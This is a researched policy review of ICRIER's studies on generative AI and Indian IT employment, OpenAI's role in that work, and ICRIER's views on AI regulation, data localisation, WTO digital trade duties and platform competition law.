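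It also requires the extra demand to reach Indian workers, and the report gives little reason to be confident of that. If software gets cheaper, a foreign bank may order more of it from Bengaluru, or it may have its own staff write it with AI. The survey doesn't show which is more likely, because it covered the suppliers and not their customers.

The authors warn that their conclusions may need revisiting if the use of generative AI "expands dramatically" or if firms deploy artificial general intelligence and humanoid robots at scale. They don't say how much expansion would count as dramatic.

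### OpenAI's part

According to the acknowledgements, the idea for the study came up in January 2025 in discussions with two OpenAI employees, Pragya Misra and Ronnie Chatterji, the company's chief economist. The authors also thank other OpenAI staff and an adviser, and they label several charts "ICRIER-OpenAI survey". They don't say how much support OpenAI gave or whether it could comment on drafts.

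The two organisations had also worked together on public policy. ICRIER's *AI Economics* (2025) describes a closed-door meeting they held in a Delhi hotel in March 2025. Chatterji spoke on how AI would transform the economy, and Nageswaran, the chief economic adviser, spoke on labour. The agenda also listed officials from five ministries, including those for labour and for electronics and IT. An OpenAI engineer presented possible uses of AI in India.

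OpenAI has an obvious interest in a finding that its products help workers instead of replacing them, and ICRIER's standard funding disclaimer doesn't remove that interest. The IT industry was also involved in the study. Staff from HCLTech, Infosys, Tech Mahindra and Genpact advised on the pilot survey, and Bhasin, who chairs ICRIER and founded Genpact, arranged discussions with industry figures.

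None of this shows that a sponsor changed a result. Mishra and colleagues published the 65% figure, the decline in entry-level jobs and the full questionnaire, so outsiders can check their reasoning. The problem is that they present the results too boldly. They say "Everyone has opinions, but we have the data," but their survey didn't measure employment.

The launch publicity was more careful about the cause of the hiring slowdown. According to Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026), the researchers said that the slowdown matched a wider trend since the pandemic and that AI alone could not explain it. The same caution should apply to the good news about productivity and to the demand for developers. In the news agency coverage, Rediff's version opened with the absence of mass layoffs, while Bernama (2026), Malaysia's news agency, opened with firms hiring fewer people at entry level.

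### What other evidence shows

*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (July 2026) has the comparison that ICRIER's survey lacks. Its author followed 13 listed Indian IT companies from the 2010 to the 2025 financial year and scored each one's exposure based on its lines of business, using American ratings of how much language models can affect each occupation. The author then examined whether more exposed companies diverged from less exposed ones after 2022.

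The more exposed companies cut their annual net hiring from 8.3% of staff to 3.1%, while the less exposed engineering companies stayed close to 7.7%. After the author adjusted for fixed differences between companies and for years that were good or bad for all of them, the estimated effect across the whole sample was close to zero and imprecise. In the better-quality data alone, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with a statistically significant drop of about four percentage points in net hiring. An earlier wave of AI and cloud computing around 2016 had no such effect.

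These results support ICRIER on one point, since even the most exposed companies kept adding staff. They fit less well with its central argument, because the more exposed companies hired more slowly. The results and the argument could both be true if exposed companies hired fewer people overall but more developers. However, the sample is only thirteen companies, and the end of the pandemic boom may have hurt ordinary IT services more than engineering work.

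Hiring has picked up since the survey. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that India's five largest IT service companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. The 2025 figure was low mainly because the largest of the five, Tata Consultancy Services, had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. HCLTech's workforce reached a record 230,339 in September, according to Free Press Journal's *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter* (2026).

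This growth is slow. The five companies employ more than a million people, and the analyst Gaurav Vasu told Business Standard that their net hiring for the full year would be the lowest in a decade. The rating company Crisil also expects little growth in staff numbers this financial year or next, according to Sangeetha G (2026), in *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*. However, data from the staffing firm Xpheno showed a 3% fall in headcount at major IT companies in 2026, according to the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026).

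The new figures also make it less clear which workers are losing out. ICRIER's respondents reported fewer beginners and more mid-level staff, but at the five largest companies, new graduates made up 60–65% of the net increase in 2026. Neeti Sharma, who heads the staffing company TeamLease Digital, said that layoffs were exceeding replacement hiring particularly among people with five to 12 years' experience, in work such as manual testing and software maintenance. She said AI had reduced the need for routine work in these roles. The largest companies may differ from ICRIER's mixed sample, but it would be unwise to design training policy assuming that mid-level jobs are safe.

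### Work beyond the IT industry

Most Indians don't work in offices, and *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* ranks India only 123rd of 149 countries for overall exposure to AI. The Prosus Centre's brief *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market* (Malik and Jain, 2026) covers the whole economy. It combines official data on productivity, employment and occupations and divides the economy into four groups.

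- In sectors that employ many people at low productivity, they see little risk of displacement for now. The greater danger is that workers miss out on the gains from AI.
- In manufacturing, they expect some automation, along with chances to earn more from services attached to production.
- In knowledge-intensive services, they think AI may make workers more capable, but only with a high level of training.
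- In public and social services, they expect potentially huge productivity gains.

The brief is a framework for thinking about policy, and its forecasts are less well grounded than a measurement of jobs already lost or gained would be. It recommends investing in skills, infrastructure and institutions to spread AI widely. In an August 2025 newspaper column, Malik, Jain and Shailly Gupta had argued that AI could bring inclusive growth if the government made the right choices. That claim is more conditional than the one in the jobs report, where long-run gains follow from the normal working of markets.

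The speakers at ICRIER's November 2025 session were gloomier. Rajora (2025), in *India Needs To Find Vocations Least Impacted By AI*, reports Daron Acemoglu as saying that AI would harm many developing countries if it moved towards automation, because middle-skilled workers are still their main advantage. Acemoglu also warned that true advances in AI would close many of the paths to growth that India and South-East Asian countries had followed. This directly challenges the jobs report's claim that this time is no different, since cheaper software would do little for Indian employment if customers no longer needed Indian workers to make it.

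Nageswaran shared the concern. He said India needed eight million new jobs a year and that large companies would become less inclined to hire. He wanted to make work such as elder care, counselling and plumbing respectable and "fashionable" for students. ICRIER published its much more hopeful report three months later.

### Use by government

Documented cases of the government using this work are hard to find, but officials knew about it. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog commented on a draft of the jobs report, and Nageswaran took part in both the meeting with OpenAI and the Acemoglu session.

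But the government had taken a similar position before ICRIER's survey. The IT ministry had earlier told Parliament that AI was "not leading to any job losses" and was adding to what workers could do, according to The Hindu. When a member of Parliament asked in August 2025 how many jobs had been lost to AI, the Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Impact of AI on Employment* (2025) relied on a report by the industry association NASSCOM.

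The AI Impact Summit in Delhi opened within days of the jobs report's launch and included a session on AI and the labour market. The Government of India's summary, *Labour Market Resilience in Focus as India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), refers to "emerging international evidence" and notes early signs of pressure on younger workers in roles exposed to AI.

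## What rules does ICRIER's research favour for AI, data and digital platforms?

ICRIER's researchers favour targeted AI rules over one comprehensive law. They also support setting obligations in advance for a small number of dominant platforms and keeping digital trade free of customs duties. They disagree about how much India's reliance on foreign AI models matters. Most of this work consists of policy briefs and summaries of other people's research, so it is more useful as a guide to the options than as evidence of what each would achieve.

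### Who should answer for a general-purpose model?

ICRIER's main text on AI rules is *Ethics and Governance of AI*, a 2026 report by Shiva Kanwar, a fellow at the Prosus Centre. It summarises four webinars that the centre ran from October 2025 to January 2026. The first covered how the European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products.

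The Act puts most of its duties on the companies that make these models. They must write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses what the Act calls "systemic risks", its maker must also test it, assess its risks, track incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

But much of the harm arises in the products. Kanwar cites Character AI, a chatbot service that a mother sued after her son's suicide. The model underneath such a service might face the strictest duties, but the service itself would face little beyond basic transparency rules because it isn't tied to one of the Act's high-risk uses. This somewhat understates the Act, which also bans AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause serious harm.

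Neither side has all the information it needs to prevent such harm, because the model's maker doesn't know who will use the model or for what, and the product company can't see how it works. For high-risk products the Act requires a written agreement between the two, but it leaves open how much the maker must disclose, whether the product company may audit the model, and who is liable when something goes wrong. A few model makers dominate the market, so small developers often have to accept their terms. The law professor Martin Ebers, the session's main speaker, sees a basic mismatch between where the duties fall and where harm occurs.

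Indian developers have the same problem, and it is harder for them because their suppliers are mostly foreign. If an Indian product built on an American model harms someone, it may be unclear which country's regulator is responsible.

Kanwar suggests that India focus on the riskiest models and uses, with thresholds that could depend on computing scale, the setting in which a firm uses the AI, or the AI's inherent risk. A threshold based on computing scale would apply to the makers of large models, as in the EU, but would miss a small chatbot company with vulnerable users. A threshold based on the setting would fit Ebers's criticism better.

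### Energy, public opinion and sovereignty

At the second webinar, Friederike Rohde of the Technical University of Berlin presented a framework of 19 criteria and 67 indicators for judging whether an AI system is sustainable. The framework covers social and economic effects as well as energy and water. Some of the figures in Kanwar's chapter need checking before reuse. For example, it says a single AI query may use 500 millilitres of water, but the research estimate usually quoted is about 500 millilitres for ten to fifty answers.

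Jack Stilgoe of University College London presented a survey of AI researchers at the third. The researchers were more optimistic than the public about AI's benefits but had similar worries about disinformation, cybercrime and the unauthorised use of data. About half thought artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) was inevitable. Many believed people would trust AI more if they understood it better. Speakers objected that public doubts often reflect real differences in values, or concern about who will be left worse off, rather than ignorance.

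In the final session Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, compared the BRICS countries. He defined AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. This requires computing power, data, electricity, internet access, skills, cybersecurity and sound rules, and a weakness in one can waste investment in the others. In Brazil, 78% of people lack an internet connection that is affordable and good enough for full use, so Belli's framework implies that buying more chips would do little for most Brazilians.

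The advice from these sessions sometimes conflicts. To save energy, Kanwar suggests that India consider adapting existing models instead of training new giant ones. But many of the best existing models are foreign, and the advice from the sovereignty session was to develop alternatives in India. Models that anyone can download and run would reduce this conflict, although India would still depend on others to make the next version.

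### Kanwar's advice and the government's guidelines

It is often hard to tell whose view Kanwar is reporting, because many passages credit "the discussion" and cite a recording of the whole session. The author's own advice is clearest in the last chapter, which makes four main recommendations:

- use the principles of digital public infrastructure (DPI) as an alternative to private control of AI;
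- require sustainability assessments for the infrastructure that the government's India AI Mission pays for, and energy and water standards for data centres that get public support;
- improve coordination between the competition, data protection and sector regulators, and arrange exchanges between researchers and regulators;
- give the public a say in which AI systems India develops, as well as in how it regulates them.

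The IT ministry published its India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, about a week after the first webinar. The guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments, and they conclude that India doesn't need a separate AI law for now. Kanwar's report doesn't discuss them, but both documents favour gradual steps over a comprehensive law, call for ministries and regulators to coordinate better, and describe DPI as an Indian strength.

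Kanwar is less satisfied with existing law, which the report says deals inadequately with liability for harm caused by AI and with transparency in automated decisions. The guidelines also say that liability needs clarifying, but they leave more to companies' own commitments, whereas Kanwar's sustainability assessments would be compulsory. But the report doesn't draft a liability rule or say which automated decisions a company should have to explain, so a ministry would have to work out most of the details.

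### Should India keep its data at home?

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data in the country where a company collected it. Supporters in India often say that local data will help Indian firms build competitive AI. Kanwar reports that the evidence for this is weak, because moving data to a server in India doesn't by itself improve anyone's AI. Localisation may also make people less safe from their own government, since India has no comprehensive surveillance law and the police may find local data easier to obtain.

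According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Great Disconnect*, the Indian government has also argued to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that freer data flows strengthen established online platforms. That worry is reasonable, but localisation alone wouldn't solve the problem. If Meta moved its Indian users' data from Singapore to Mumbai, it would still control the data and its Indian rivals would still have no access to it. Rules on sharing or combining data would address the problem more directly.

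### Customs duties on digital trade

In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions". They have never defined the term, but people usually take it to include downloaded software, films and music. Members renewed this moratorium repeatedly until March 2026.

Mishra and colleagues argue in the 2026 SIDE report that India should rethink its opposition to the moratorium. India exported about $328 billion of digitally delivered services in 2025, more than any country except the United States, Britain and Ireland. That is about a third of the total for all the developing countries in the report. Mishra and colleagues think India's trade policy still treats the country mainly as an importer.

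The advice was out of date when the report came out in May. *WTO & E-commerce Moratorium* (Srishti, Mukherjee and Banerjee, 2026), another ICRIER publication, explains that India had long supported temporary extensions but opposed a permanent moratorium. At the WTO's ministerial meeting in Cameroon in March 2026, India agreed to an extension until 2030 if a separate moratorium on certain intellectual property complaints ran for the same period. The meeting ended without a deal, mainly because of a dispute between Brazil and the United States, and the e-commerce moratorium lapsed on 31 March.

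Srishti and colleagues argue that India should want it back because the country has run a surplus in these services since 2005, and so has more to lose from other countries' duties than it could gain from its own. They add that domestic sales taxes are easier to collect on digital services than border tariffs. Estimates of the revenue that developing countries give up vary widely. Srishti and colleagues cite nearly $25 billion a year, while the Council on Foreign Relations cites a study that put the loss at $5.1 billion under the tariffs countries actually apply and $10 billion under the maximum rates they have agreed to.

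The $328 billion figure probably overstates what is at stake for India. Most of these exports are computer and business services, and Srishti and colleagues themselves say it is technically difficult to charge customs duty on services that never pass through a customs post. If so, other countries would also struggle to tax India's exports this way. A stronger reason to act is that other countries are already making rules without India. In May 2026 a group led by the United States promised not to charge one another these duties, and 66 WTO members are working to bring a wider e-commerce agreement into force by mid-2027.

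ICRIER researchers suggest that India explore a package with the EU, the United States and Brazil that would combine a four-year extension of the moratorium on e-commerce duties with a permanent WTO committee on digital trade. They also suggest that India weigh the costs and benefits of joining the e-commerce agreement. In July, the Business Standard editorial *Future of Digital Trade* (2026) treated the moratorium as expired and warned that new duties could invite retaliation.

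### How data gives platforms power

ICRIER's work on competition draws more on economic theory. Jakhu and Malik (2026), in *Economics of Data-Driven Markets*, rely mainly on three models to explain what can happen when a company collects data in one market and uses it in another.

- In a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller, data about users makes it cheaper to improve a product. A better product attracts more users, who supply more data, until one firm dominates. It can then use the data to enter a related market and dominate that too. Smaller rivals stop innovating because they expect the large firm to copy them at lower cost.
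- In a model by Jakhu and Roy Chowdhury, a monopolist uses data from its main service to make advertisements less annoying on a second service, where it has a rival. It collects too little data for society's good when competition in the second market is weak, and too much when competition is moderate. When competition is strong, it may drive the rival out.
- In a model by Chen and colleagues, two firms merge. The merged firm cuts prices in one market to attract users and collect data, then uses the data in the other market to charge each customer close to the most they would pay.

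Using data across markets can also improve search results and recommendations, so it could help or harm consumers overall. The possible remedies involve similar trade-offs.

| Rule | Possible benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before collecting data | Users have more control | One user's data reveals things about others, and small firms bear more of the burden |
| Ban on combining data across services | Rivals face a smaller data advantage | Services may get worse and prices may rise |
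| Compulsory data sharing | Rivals can improve their products | Firms have less reason to collect and analyse data |
| Portability and interoperability | Users can switch more easily | It helps little if there is no good rival, and opening systems to others can weaken privacy |

Jakhu and Malik conclude that consent isn't enough, because it leaves the platform's data advantage in place. They would allow stronger rules where extra users give the leading firm a large and lasting advantage and rivals can't get similar data at reasonable cost. Two European merger decisions illustrate the second condition. The European Commission let Google buy Fitbit only if it kept Fitbit's health data out of its advertising business. It let Apple buy the music-recognition app Shazam without conditions, because Apple's rivals could get similar data elsewhere.

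### The WhatsApp case

India's main test of these ideas is the case over WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy, which made users accept wider data sharing with its parent company, Meta, or stop using the app. In November 2024 the Competition Commission of India fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees (about $25.3 million), according to Wolters Kluwer's *Analysing CCI’s Order on WhatsApp’s 2021 Privacy Policy*. The commission treated privacy as part of a product's quality and reasoned that a dominant firm harms users by weakening their privacy, even if the service stays free. It also found that WhatsApp's data strengthened Meta in online advertising.

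The commission ordered WhatsApp to let users opt out of the sharing and banned it for five years from sharing data for Meta's advertising. An appeal tribunal upheld the fine in November 2025 but removed the ban. Meta and WhatsApp then appealed the tribunal's judgment to the Supreme Court, and the commission filed a cross-appeal, as Lily Thomas' *Meta Platforms Inc. & WhatsApp LLC Versus Competition Commission of India* records. On 23 February 2026 WhatsApp told the court it would comply with the directions on user choice and transparency, according to Fox Mandal's *WhatsApp to Comply with Data Sharing Directions Main Case Still Before SC*. The deadline for compliance was 16 March, and the main appeals were still pending in April, according to Thapliyal (2026), in *WhatsApp LLC & Meta Platforms Inc v. Competition Commission of India*.

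Jakhu and Malik welcome the commission's move beyond consent. By their reasoning, the tribunal's judgment left the weaker part of the remedy in place, because many users won't change a setting and Meta can still use the data of those who don't opt out. They and Maria Khan published a newspaper column on the case four days before WhatsApp's statement to the court. Its headline, as ICRIER (2026) lists it, called the case "a pivotal battle for India's digital space".

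### Rules before or after the harm?

Competition authorities usually act after a firm has abused its power, while ex ante rules place duties on large platforms in advance. India's draft Digital Competition Bill, published by a government committee in March 2024, would place such duties on companies that the commission designates as "systemically significant". An earlier version of the bill would have stopped such a company from using its business customers' private data to compete against them, and from combining personal data across services without consent.

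Jain, Kanwar and Dhadwal (2024), in *Regulating Competition in Digital Markets*, largely support ex ante rules for India. They want the authorities to study each type of service before writing duties to suit it, so that an app store and a search engine wouldn't face identical rules. Jakhu and Malik also want market studies first, and would add data-sharing duties that the draft lacks, such as giving rival search engines access to query and click data on fair terms.

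Such duties could help the young companies that Prosus invests in. The authors also insist on strong evidence before any designation, which could protect a Prosus company that had become dominant.

The best argument against ex ante rules is that they can ban useful conduct before anyone has shown that it does harm. Jain and colleagues report that American critics argue a platform favouring its own products doesn't always hurt consumers. Canada's Competition Bureau similarly objected that size is a problem only when a dominant firm uses its position to harm competition. Opponents can also draw on Jakhu and Malik's survey of the theory, which includes a model by Krämer and Shekhar in which stopping a company from using data across its services reduces innovation and leaves consumers worse off in both markets.

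Supporters reply that cases take years and that a market may be beyond repair by the time they end. The WhatsApp dispute, for example, is now more than five years old. A recent Supreme Court judgment may slow future cases further because it requires the commission to analyse effects rigorously before finding an abuse of dominance, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* (2026). But ICRIER's compromise would bring back some of the delay that ex ante rules are supposed to avoid, because studying every service also takes time. Neither brief proposes a deadline for these studies.

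In 2025 Parliament's Standing Committee on Finance examined the Competition Commission of India's digital role, hearing from the commission and the corporate affairs ministry (*Evolving Role of Competition Commission of India in the Economy*, 2025). In January 2026 Jakhu and Malik described the draft bill as "being reconsidered".

### Can India prosper as a user of foreign AI?

Mishra and colleagues are fairly relaxed about India's reliance on foreign AI. They compare it to earlier fears about the internet, when most search engines and platforms were Western. In hindsight, they write, those fears "appear overstated", because China, India, Brazil and Indonesia all used the internet to create growth and jobs. They say India was right to stay out of the most expensive parts of the AI race and should use its large pool of skilled workers to build applications.

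Kanwar is more worried, because a foreign company or government can restrict access to the models and cloud computing Indian firms depend on, and this also makes it harder for India to regulate AI. The SIDE launch panel with Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change started from a related concern about who captures AI's value.

The comparison with the internet is weaker than Mishra and colleagues suggest. China, their largest example, kept out many American platforms and built its own, so its success isn't evidence that a country can safely rely on foreign ones. An Indian firm that builds on a foreign model also depends on a supplier that can raise prices or launch a competing product. Mishra and colleagues themselves warn that concentrated production of chips and models could reinforce existing inequalities, and they find that advanced economies account for about four-fifths of the world's digitally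 delivered exports, although most users live elsewhere.

### Opening up AI through public infrastructure

One proposal is to treat some of what AI developers need as digital public infrastructure (DPI), with open systems that work together. This was the subject of Shankar Maruwada's January 2026 session at the Prosus Centre. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the government provide shared datasets and places to test new products, and create early demand through its own purchasing. They also want startups to have easier access to affordable computing.

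UPI is the model for this. Companies could share datasets much as they share the payment system, because one developer's use of a dataset doesn't stop another from using it. But two startups can't use the same chip at full capacity at the same time, so somebody has to pay for more chips and decide who gets them. ICRIER hasn't explained how a public system would do this.

Another risk is that the state becomes the new gatekeeper. Participants in the sovereignty webinar feared that DPI could create an "alt big tech" with the same concentration of power. Kanwar accepts this concern and asks for safeguards, but doesn't specify them.

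### Severe risks from advanced AI

ICRIER's authors pay little attention to the possibility that the most capable models could help people carry out large-scale attacks or escape human control. Kanwar mentions the EU's duties for models with systemic risks. The webinar on AI researchers covered alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, but the discussion was mainly about whose values a system should follow in a country as diverse as India. The SIDE report's chapter on the costs of digitalisation covers trade imbalances, ransomware, email leaks and electronic waste.

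This gap affects Kanwar's criticism of the EU. Putting more duties on product companies makes sense if the main dangers are harmful chatbots and unfair decisions. But if a model can help an amateur design a weapon, the danger is present in many products, and the model's maker is best placed to test for it and fix it. India would then need to keep strong duties on model makers as well as add duties for the firms that use their models.

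### Use by government

ICRIER's authors have good access to officials on these subjects. Aahana Srishti is an assistant director in the commerce ministry, and Arpita Mukherjee has served on government expert committees on trade and services exports. Pritam Banerjee heads the Centre for WTO Studies at the Indian Institute of Foreign Trade. The Department of Administrative Reforms and Public Grievances organised one of the events on the 2025 SIDE report.

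The recent publications are unlikely to have changed policy, given when they came out. India accepted the longer moratorium in March 2026, before ICRIER published either of its 2026 arguments for one. Srishti, Mukherjee and Banerjee had written about India's options in a 2024 working paper, but their brief doesn't say that the government used it, and describes India's new position as closer to that of the industry association NASSCOM. Jain and colleagues published their brief a month after the draft competition bill came out, and Jakhu and Malik published theirs more than a year after the WhatsApp order.
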